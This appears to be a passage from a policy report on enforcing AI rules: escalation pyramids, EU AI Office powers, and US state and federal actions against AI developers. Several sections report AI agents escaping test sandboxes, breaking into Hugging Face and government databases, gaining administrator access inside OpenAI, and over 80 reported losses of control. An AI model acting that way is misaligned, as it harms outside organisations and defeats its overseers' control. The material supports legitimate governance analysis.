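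A company denied new chips could still use the ones it already had to run the model that caused the trouble. Denial therefore works slowly, and suits persistent refusal to comply better than an emergency. It would also have to cover rented computing, or the developer could use a cloud provider instead. A government that depends on its leading AI company for defence or tax revenue may also hesitate to cripple it. This is less of a problem with fines, because the government can set them at any level.

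The proposal depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous concentrations of chips. Belfield acknowledges that it would be much less attractive if developers found far more efficient methods or could spread training over many small sites. The international version would take years or decades to build. A national version could start sooner because governments already know who the largest buyers are. They would still have to decide which breaches justify such a severe response and how a developer could regain its supply.

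## Escalation: from a request for information to removal from the market

Regulators usually try a mild response first to find out whether a harsher one is needed. A safety inspector who finds an unlabelled bottle of acid asks the factory to label it, and fines or closes the factory only if it keeps ignoring her. The threat of the next step gives a company a reason to respond to the current one.

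### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known account of escalation is *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. They drew enforcement as a pyramid. At the wide base, the regulator tries persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then seeks a civil penalty, then a criminal one, then suspends the company's licence. At the narrow top, it revokes the licence permanently. The regulator moves back down the pyramid when the company complies.

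The argument for starting with persuasion is that companies break rules for different reasons, and the regulator can't tell in advance which reason applies. Some have misunderstood the rule and will comply once it is explained, while others have calculated that they gain by breaking it. Punishing every company antagonises those that would have cooperated and may lead them to hide things, but persuasion alone won't stop those that expect to gain from breaking the rule. Easing the punishment once a company complies also matters, because otherwise the company gains nothing by complying.

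Escalation also saves staff time. Suppose an agency supervises 30 developers, and a full evaluation of one developer's model takes six people two months. Evaluating all 30 would take 360 months of staff time. If a letter is enough for 20 developers and a formal demand for another 7, the agency has to evaluate only 3, which takes 36 months plus the time spent on letters and demands.

Escalation depends on the regulator having a severe measure in reserve. Ayres and Braithwaite called such an agency a "benign big gun", because it can be polite when everyone knows what it could do. The study of American paper mills fits this view, since enforcement measures that cost the mills no money had no detectable effect. Persuasion probably works best on companies that know which measures will follow if it fails.

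### When the middle step is missing

Suppose a regulator's only powers are to write letters and to order a model off the market. A developer is three months late with a risk assessment. The delay adds perhaps $20 million to the expected harm from the model, while withdrawing the model would cost the developer and its customers $500 million. No sensible official would order the withdrawal, and the developer knows this, so it can ignore the letters.

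The regulator could also have a middle step, such as barring the developer from signing up new business customers until it files the assessment. If that step costs everyone $5 million, an official could reasonably impose it, which gives the developer some reason to take the letters seriously.

A missing middle step can also lead a regulator to do too much. The US government had no AI-specific power to demand a repair to Claude Fable 5's safeguards, so it used export controls, and every user lost access to the model for 18 days over a single reported jailbreak. If the government had been able to require a fix within a week, and to suspend the model if Anthropic failed, it might have obtained the same classifier with much less disruption.

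### Fixed escalation in American banking

In the pyramid, officials choose when to move up. This lets them fit the response to the company, but also put off an unpleasant decision. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, American regulators let many insolvent lenders stay open in the hope that they would recover. Some gambled with their remaining funds and lost much more.

Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, a system that requires regulators to act as a bank's capital falls. Capital absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. Tier 1 capital is mostly shareholders' money, and common equity is its most strictly defined part. The first three ratios in the table compare capital with assets weighted by risk, while the leverage ratio compares Tier 1 capital with unweighted assets.

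| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 | Common equity | Leverage | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more | No deposits through brokers without an FDIC waiver |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% | A plan to restore capital, usually within 45 days; limits on growth, acquisitions and new branches |
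| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% | At least one stronger measure, such as selling shares or replacing managers; limits on executives' pay |
| Critically undercapitalised | Not used | Not used | Not used | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | A receiver or conservator within 90 days, unless the regulator and the FDIC agree on a better course |

One low ratio is enough to move a bank down a category. For example, a bank with $1 billion in assets and $45 million in Tier 1 capital has a leverage ratio of 4.5%. If it loses $10 million, the ratio falls to about 3.5%, and the bank must submit a plan. Another $10 million loss takes the ratio to about 2.6%, and the regulator must impose a stronger measure. After losing $6 million more, the bank has $19 million left, just under 2% of its assets, and the 90 days begin. They deliberately begin while the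 bank still has some capital, because closing it early leaves less for the insurance fund to pay.

Fixed escalation is only as reliable as the measure that triggers it. Silicon Valley Bank was well capitalised by these ratios until it failed in March 2023. The ratios left out much of the fall in the value of its bonds, and depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day.

AI regulators have no measure as good as a bank's capital. But some facts about a developer are easy to establish, such as whether it answered a letter on time. A legislature could require a regulator to open formal proceedings against any developer that is 30 days late with requested documents, and leave it to officials to judge whether a model is dangerous.

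### The AI Office's ladder

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, acting mainly through its AI Office, a fairly complete set of enforcement steps for general-purpose models, and officials decide when to take them. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the main powers as designed to escalate in sequence, but the Act lets the Commission skip several of them.

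The AI Office has held informal talks with developers, called **technical compliance dialogue**, since August 2025. The AI Act's enforcement powers include no article on these talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes them as "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where talks aren't enough. The Act separately allows, but does not require, a "structured dialogue" before a request for information, for access to a model or for a measure.

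**Scientific-panel alert (Article 90).** A panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must give reasons. According to Springlex's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel*, the Commission can then decide whether to use its powers to assess the matter, after informing the AI Board of member-state representatives. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also complain to the AI Office under Article 89.

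Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep, and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the possible fines.

**Model evaluation (Article 92).** The Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Under the article, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, it can do this if the information from an Article 91 request was insufficient or if it wants to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the panel.

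**Required measures (Article 93).** The Commission can require a provider to comply with its basic duties. It can also require the provider to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk.

**Binding commitments (Article 93(3)).** During a structured dialogue, the provider of a systemic-risk model may offer commitments to reduce a risk. The Commission can make these binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour.

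Under Article 93(1)(c), the Commission can require a provider to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

**Fines (Article 101).** The Commission can fine a provider that broke the Act intentionally or negligently, up to the 3% limit discussed earlier. It can also fine a provider for refusing to cooperate with the other steps in this list.

The table shows which steps depend on an earlier one, and which refusals the Commission can punish separately.

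| Step | What has to come first | Can the Commission fine a refusal on its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | Nothing | No |
| Request for information | Nothing | Yes, and also an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer |
| Model evaluation | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk to investigate | Yes, for refusing access |
| Measure: comply with basic duties | Nothing specific | Yes |
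| Measure: reduce a systemic risk | An evaluation that raised serious concern | Yes |
| Binding commitments | An offer by the provider | Unclear, but the Commission can reopen the case |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Nothing specific | Yes |
| Fine for breaking the Act | Preliminary findings and a chance to reply | Not applicable |

The Act's wording therefore allows the Commission to require a withdrawal without first sending a letter, but such a decision would be hard to defend. Article 93 allows measures only "where necessary and appropriate", and a court would ask why a milder measure would not have worked.

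The escalation ladder also has a gap near the middle. The compliance power in the European Commission's *Article 93* covers Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as technical documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU, but it does not mention Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. If a provider's risk assessment is poor, the Commission can evaluate the model and then require the provider to reduce the risk, seek a fine, or restrict the model. It apparently can't use the compliance power to require a better assessment, which would be quicker and easier.

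The penalties don't get steeper either. Christoph gives a lower limit, 1% of turnover, for refusing information or access, but the European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same 3% limit for all four grounds. This usefully discourages companies from ignoring even a letter, but it also means the maximum fine is the same for defying a withdrawal order as for withholding a document. A company with $50 billion in turnover that earned $7 million a day from a model in Europe would lose about as much from seven months off the market as from the largest possible fine. Open defiance is unlikely, since the Commission could start another case and customers would notice, but a withdrawal order should still be harder to ignore than a request for information.

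### What the procedural rules add

The Act left the details of evaluations and fines to a later set of rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). These rules came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The most useful addition lets the Commission ask for access to a model's weights, source code and host computers, and for the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would show what the evaluators did, so that the provider can't collect the test questions and train its next model on them.

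Before these powers began, the Commission could not compel developers to give it access to their models and had to persuade them instead. In May 2026, OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model built for security work, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had led to no agreement on access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

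The rules also set out the procedure for cases that may end in a fine. The Commission opens proceedings, though it can request information, evaluate a model and require measures without doing so. It sends its preliminary findings to the provider, which can see the file and has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the case with a formal decision.

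A closed case can reopen if the provider breaks its commitments, if the measures don't work, if the provider gave misleading information, or if the risks from the model change significantly. The regulator can therefore ease enforcement when a company cooperates and still escalate again later, an approach Ayres and Braithwaite would probably support.

A company can't easily avoid a fine by delaying its replies. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, and each request for information or access restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

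### From the August requests to possible proceedings

The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic when its powers took effect. Both companies had briefed the Commission on their agents' break-ins before the public heard about them, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). An official said on 31 July that the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally".

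The first formal requests went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely to be right, because Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers and saw the process at first hand. The 29th was also a Saturday, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend.

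Companies had to answer the letters of 24 August, although the letters' title caused some confusion. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information", and in EU law a company may often decline a simple request. Mondaq explains that the AI Act lets companies decline simple requests about certain AI systems under the AI Office's supervision, but a company that chooses to answer and misleads the Office risks a fine. The letters concerned models, however, and the rules for models don't distinguish between simple and binding requests. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 lets the Commission fine one that doesn't. A company that failed to reply because it took "simple" to mean "voluntary" might persuade the Commission to reduce the fine.

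Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* reported on 1 September that more than thirty companies had received requests for information. Virkkunen later said that about ten companies, those with the most advanced models, got questions about safety, and about twenty got questions about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*. The safety letters covered how companies protected their models, used outside evaluators and monitored models already on the market, and came with guidance on how an outside evaluation should work.

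The copyright letters show the pyramid in use. According to Mondaq, they went to companies that had neither published a proper summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. Persuasion had failed, so the AI Office moved up one step.

Virkkunen first named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the requests in October, in an interview reported in dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Chinese companies had also received requests. Google received one too, according to krone.at's *Warnung vor KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit*, which describes such requests as a first step towards a possible investigation.

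Accounts of the next step differ. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed people, reports that the Commission asked both companies in October about the incidents. Punto Informatico likewise describes a request that followed Virkkunen's meeting with the scientific panel on 9 October, but the subjects it lists are those of the August letters. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that specific questions about the incidents had gone to the two companies on 6 November. Hers is the only first-hand account with an exact date, so 6 November is the safest date for those questions. The Commission may well have made a less detailed request in October.

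The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which of them had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that her officials still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. If so, a request for information is of limited use, because a company can't hand over what it never recorded. The natural next step would then be to evaluate the model and the environment it runs in.

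Both companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents IA*. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both that month but might wait until January. The Commission's spokesperson responded that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Earlier news reports of an EU "investigation" used the word loosely, since no formal proceedings had begun.

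Opening proceedings would start the route to a fine and commit the Commission to ending the case with a decision, but it would give the Commission no new power to collect evidence. Reaching a decision could take a long time. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X within months of the main duties taking effect, as Christoph notes. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after opening the case.

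### Whether the Act covers models still being tested

OpenAI and Anthropic have a strong legal argument that the AI Act doesn't apply to models before their release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before release. An unreleased model took part in the attack on Hugging Face during a test. If the exemption covers that model, OpenAI had no duty under the Act to assess its risks or report what it did.

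The best counter-argument comes from Article 55, which requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may arise from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Mentioning development would be odd if no duty applied until the model was finished. A company's lawyers could reasonably answer that Article 55 covers only models that meet the definition, so "development" must mean further work on a model already on the market.

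Article 2(8) also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from its exemption, but that phrase fits OpenAI's test poorly, even though the test involved Hugging Face's real servers. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI intended its test to stay in an isolated environment.

A Commission official took a position between these, telling Punto Informatico that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing. The official said the Act applies once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face.

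The official's interpretation seems to lead to a sensible result, since people outside the laboratory need protection from an escaped model whether or not it is for sale. But it fits the law awkwardly. The most useful duties, such as assessing risks and securing the test environment, have to be performed before an escape, yet under this interpretation they would apply only after one. The duty to report an incident fits much better, because it arises after the incident anyway.

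Bloomberg's sources suggested instead that the incidents show a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That theory would address the cause of the escape, but it conflicts more directly with the exemption because it applies a duty to the research itself. Punto Informatico suggests that the Commission's broad interpretation could lead to its first legal battles with the companies.

Some facts could make the Commission's case easier. The exemption covers only the period before a model reaches the market, so it wouldn't help a company whose agents ran on a model already available to European customers. Harm to a European organisation would also support the claim that the EU market was affected, which is presumably why the Commission asked about it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the EU's code of practice, which covers development. But the code is voluntary, and Article 101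 mentions it only as a factor to consider in setting fines.

The duties for new models began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor. The Hugging Face break-in took place in July, before those powers took effect. European law generally forbids a penalty that wasn't in force at the time of the conduct, so a fine for the break-in itself could be overturned on appeal. The Commission would have a stronger case over failures that continued into August, a misleading answer to its requests, or the OpenAI research model that reached the internet in September. Providers generally have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

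### When a single breach is too many

The pyramid relies on a company changing its behavior after the regulator responds to a breach. That works well for late paperwork, but it fails if the first serious breach helps someone release a pathogen. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black, two British scholars of regulation, made this objection in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), arguing that where the risk is catastrophic, a regulator may have to go to the higher levels at once.

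The danger grows with the time spent on the lower steps. Suppose a model on the market has a 2% chance each month of causing irreversible harm. The regulator spends one month in dialogue, two waiting for documents, three evaluating the model and two getting a measure in place. Over those eight months, the chance of irreversible harm is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%. If the regulator starts with the evaluation, the process takes five months and the chance is about 10%. If it can suspend the model within a month, the chance is 2%. A missing copyright summary does no irreversible harm in eight months, so going through every step in that case does very little damage.

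This suggests choosing the first step according to the worst harm that could occur during escalation. Braithwaite's later work treats starting at the base of the pyramid as a presumption, which a regulator can set aside when the danger is great enough. The AI Act allows this, since the Commission can go straight to an evaluation when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports a related argument from Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit. She wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident.

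A regulator that starts with a stronger measure acts on weaker evidence, so it will sometimes restrict a model that was safe. A company that is coerced at first contact also has less reason to volunteer information later. Accepting these drawbacks makes sense for a model that may help build weapons, but much less sense as a way to treat every developer.

Interim measures can remove a model from the market faster, and are the closest thing in the AI Act to an emergency power over general-purpose models. Under the procedural rules, the Commission can issue a temporary order before it opens proceedings, including one that keeps a model off the market. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a *prima facie* finding that the provider has broken the Act, which means that the evidence looks sufficient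 at first sight.

The Commission's record in competition cases suggests that it will rarely issue interim orders. It has had a similar power there since 2004 but had used it only once by December 2025, according to Mondaq's *AI Tools Under The Antitrust Spotlight*. An AI company could also challenge the power itself. Under the Act, the Commission was to write "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for its proceedings, and a company might argue that an emergency ban is neither. The Commission could reply that the Act already lets it restrict or withdraw a model, so the rules only add a quicker procedure. Article 101 doesn't list ignoring an interim order as grounds for a fine, although the company could still be fined for the underlying breach.

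A more basic weakness is that withdrawal and interim bans mostly act on the market. A recall can't retrieve copies of a model once its developer has published the weights, and there is nothing to withdraw if the model is still inside the laboratory. An order barring OpenAI's unreleased model from sale in Europe would have made no difference in July, because the agents were running in a test.

For dangers of this kind, the pyramid is more useful when regulators apply it to precautions. Missing logs, leaky test environments and monitors that nobody has switched on are small failures that tend to recur. A company can fix them before anyone gets hurt, so a regulator can raise the pressure each time it finds one. The Hugging Face break-in came about ten weeks before the September incident, when another OpenAI model got out. In that time, a regulator could have demanded proof that the company's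 test environments were secure, and insisted on access if the proof was poor. By Virkkunen's dates, the Commission sent its specific questions almost seven weeks after the September incident.

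## General law where no AI rule applies

The Hugging Face break-in fell outside SB 53's reporting duty, as Pho reported. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, still sued OpenAI over it on 16 November 2026. He used general law, which applies to every business, and cited two statutes, one of them from 1872.

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to the *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI*, the law's wording is intentionally broad, and the victims of these practices are often customers rather than competitors. Every state and the federal government have consumer protection laws that forbid businesses to deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. A public nuisance is an activity that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property of a considerable number of people, such as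 a factory whose fumes fill a town. Negligence is harming someone by failing to take reasonable care, and the person harmed can sue for compensation.

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for reasonable care, under which a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose monitoring a test of a hacking model costs $200,000 and lowers the chance of a break-in from 3% to 1%. If a break-in would cost outsiders $20 million, the monitoring prevents $400,000 of expected harm, twice its cost. Under the formula, a developer that leaves it out is negligent if the break-in happens.

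A negligence claim is less useful when the damage is purely financial, because California courts often refuse compensation for such losses. A hacked company whose staff spent a month cleaning up might recover nothing. An attorney general can sue on the public's behalf for unfair competition or public nuisance, without finding an injured person to bring the case.

### California's case against OpenAI

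The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and the business, OpenAI Group PBC. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls the suit the first by a state over the cyberattacks. No court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

The first claim is unfair competition. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested models, and that it allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. The allegation about misleading statements is more conventional. For the allegation about unauthorised entry, the state doesn't have to show that OpenAI committed a crime, since a practice can be unfair without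 being criminal. A crime might be hard to show, because computer-crime statutes generally punish people who knowingly enter a system without permission, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have chosen to attack Hugging Face.

The second claim is public nuisance. California argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. OpenAI might answer that the attack had one main victim, while a nuisance must affect a considerable number of people. The state's case is stronger if the court considers the continuing risk to everyone with a computer online rather than only past damage.

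Courts have disagreed about how far nuisance law extends. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply it to the sale of opioid painkillers and overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson. OpenAI's agents got out of a test and onto other people's computers, which is closer to the traditional nuisance case of fumes drifting onto a neighbor's land than to the sale of a lawful product.

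The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute but not SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still matter to the Unfair Competition Law claim, because a business practice is "unlawful" under that law if it breaks almost any other law.

California alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models it was testing and ran them in an environment with exploitable flaws. In the weeks before the attack, the company allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computing resources. The attack lasted about two and a half days. According to the state, OpenAI has said it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack. But according to press reports from the summer, OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems. A court would want to settle the order of events, because a company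 that missed several warnings looks more careless than one that had none.

The state also alleges that agents attacked or entered software repositories, information websites and foreign government databases with sensitive health information, and that they gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

In its complaint, California alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are cases OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been much less serious than the Hugging Face break-in, but the public can't tell which because, California alleges, OpenAI has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. The state says its subpoenas produced little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to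 outsiders.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general.

Being singled out isn't much of a legal defence for OpenAI, though the complaint is understandable because Anthropic's models also broke into real systems. A driver can't escape a speeding ticket by showing that others were speeding too, and a problem that every laboratory had identified was probably foreseeable. Evidence that competitors took the same precautions would help OpenAI more, because courts often compare a company's conduct with industry practice.

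### Safety promises as evidence of deception

A company's public promises can help the state show deception even if no law required the company to make them. The state has to show what the company told the public, what the company did, and that the difference was likely to mislead people. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. SB 53, by contrast, excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

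California applies this reasoning to OpenAI's assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes. The state alleges that the monitoring missed the escape, that the sandboxes were not secure, and that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state also alleges the company had assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight.

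A precise promise is easier to prove deceptive than a vague one. The Los Angeles Times quotes a statement by Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki that OpenAI's "first commitment is to build AI in service of humanity". A prosecutor could hardly prove that false, but could use server logs to check a claim that a monitor was running on a particular day. The date of each promise also matters, because a statement that was true when OpenAI made it does not become deceptive just because a later test went wrong.

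American privacy law partly developed through cases like this. In the 1990s few American companies had a legal duty to publish a privacy policy, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, began to treat breaking a published policy as deception. In 2012 it settled such a case against Facebook with a binding order governing how the company handled users' data. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had broken that order.

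The same could happen with AI safety frameworks, including those of developers too small to face SB 53's penalties. That would give companies another reason to write vaguely or to publish only what a statute requires. Disclosure laws limit this effect by making large developers publish something, which prosecutors can then challenge under general law if it is misleading.

A company's warnings about AI can also be used as evidence against it. Four non-profits that sued five AI companies in November cite executives' statements about catastrophic risk, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. These include the suggestion by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI development has a 25% chance of ending disastrously. California similarly notes that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Such warnings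 suggest that a company foresaw the danger, which makes a failure to take precautions harder to excuse.

Executives might therefore speak less openly about the dangers they see. Outsiders would then learn less about frontier models, since much of what they know comes from these statements. Courts can reduce this problem by giving weight to what a company did after its warning. A developer has a good defence if it took proportionate precautions against the danger it described, but not if it carried on as before.

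### What California could win

California is seeking civil penalties, the return of money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and a court order. It is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. The maximum fine under SB 53 is 400 times as large as that $2,500 penalty.

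In a separate complaint against the carmaker Hyundai, the California Attorney General describes the penalties as mandatory "for each act of unfair competition". An act could be an incident, an agent's intrusion or a misleading statement to a customer. The last row of the table uses an invented number of customers.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Penalty per defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI reported | 80 | $200,000 |
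| Each agent in the Hugging Face attack | About 700 | $1.75 million |
| Each customer who received a misleading assurance | 1 million | $2.5 billion |

With two named defendants, the penalty in the first row comes to $400,000. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in that amount about every four minutes. The one in the third row would be serious even for OpenAI, but the state would have to show that a million customers received the statement and that it was likely to mislead them.

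Per-violation penalties can add up to large totals. In 2020 a California judge counted about 275,000 violations in Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh implants. At $1,250 each, the penalties came to $344 million. An appeals court later reduced this to $302 million because the state had not shown what the company's representatives told doctors in some conversations. Under that reasoning, OpenAI's written and published assurances would be much easier to count than anything its staff said in meetings.

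The amount of profit a company would have to surrender is not fixed, but the state would have to connect that profit to the misconduct. A test that goes wrong does not produce profit directly, so California could argue that customers paid for OpenAI's products because they believed its assurances, or that careless testing got models to market sooner. The share of profit due to misleading assurances would be very difficult to work out, but if it were 1% of $10 billion, the company would give up $100 million, 500 times the penalty for 80 violations.

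The court order matters most because it could change how OpenAI tests its models. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force the company to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Reuters says the aim is to make sure OpenAI tests and develops its models safely.

An order to "test safely" would be almost useless, because the two sides already disagree about what that means. A better order would require OpenAI to have outside testers try to break out of an environment before agents with hacking skills run there, to keep a monitor running throughout, and to stop the test if the monitor fails. It would also name someone to check that OpenAI complies. These terms would create a specific gate on testing, which neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act contains.

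California law allows a penalty of up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of the order, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. That adds up to about $2.2 million over a year, which is small, but a judge can also hold a company in contempt and impose tighter terms.

A lawsuit also lets the state demand documents and question employees under oath before any judgment, and a judge can punish a company that improperly withholds evidence. California might therefore learn much more about the 80 incidents even if the case settles.

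### Florida, other states and non-profits

On 4 August a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, accusing it of failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The coalition demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that led to the break-in until it showed it could run them in a controlled way, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The demand took the form of a gate, with the burden of proof on the developer, but the letter was not legally binding. Alabama followed it with a subpoena under its consumer protection law.

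Several plaintiffs have gone to court with requests of the same kind.

| Who | Main legal grounds | What they want for AI development | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Unfair competition, public nuisance | Safe testing and monitoring at OpenAI | Suit filed 16 November |
| Florida | Consumer protection, negligence, failure to warn, public nuisance | No new OpenAI models without outside safeguards and approval | Motion pending in mid-November |
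| Eight states, in separate suits | Consumer protection | No self-improving OpenAI models unless they are aligned with human values | Suits filed in October |
| Four non-profits | Unfair competition, public nuisance | No new models from five companies | Suit filed 12 November |

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in June. He alleged that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged suicides and addicted children, and that OpenAI misrepresented its product. The suit combines the state's consumer protection statute with the older claims in the table, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development*.

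On 28 September Uthmeier asked the judge for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continued. The injunction would bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, misrepresenting how safe and accurate ChatGPT is, or developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). Uthmeier argued that OpenAI itself wanted governments to restrain it: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast."

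OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models and that it wanted policies covering the whole industry. The pause was a weak answer to a request for an injunction, which would have prevented OpenAI from restarting on its own judgment. OpenAI resumed training three days after Florida filed its motion.

However, the request is much broader than the evidence supports. It covers "any" AI model, including harmless ones, and the judge may ask how stopping new models would protect Floridians from a chatbot already on sale. A county-level court might also hesitate to control research done mostly in another state. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

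The eight states have asked the court to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values. Nobody knows how to prove this, so the condition would amount to a ban unless the court accepted weaker evidence.

The non-profits' suit would not single out OpenAI, since it also covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. But the Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property themselves. The groups claim they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California's Supreme Court accepted a claim of this kind from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim may get the groups into court, but it doesn't make a judge more likely to stop five companies from developing new models.

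### The federal inquiry

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices anywhere in the country. On 30 September it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the agency had opened the inquiry over the summer.

In October the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and planned to seek testimony from top executives, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. This mix of documents suggests that the agency may compare what the companies promised with what they did. The FTC confirmed the inquiry but did not reveal whether it had found any violation or what action might follow, according to Keith's *FTC Opens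 Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026).

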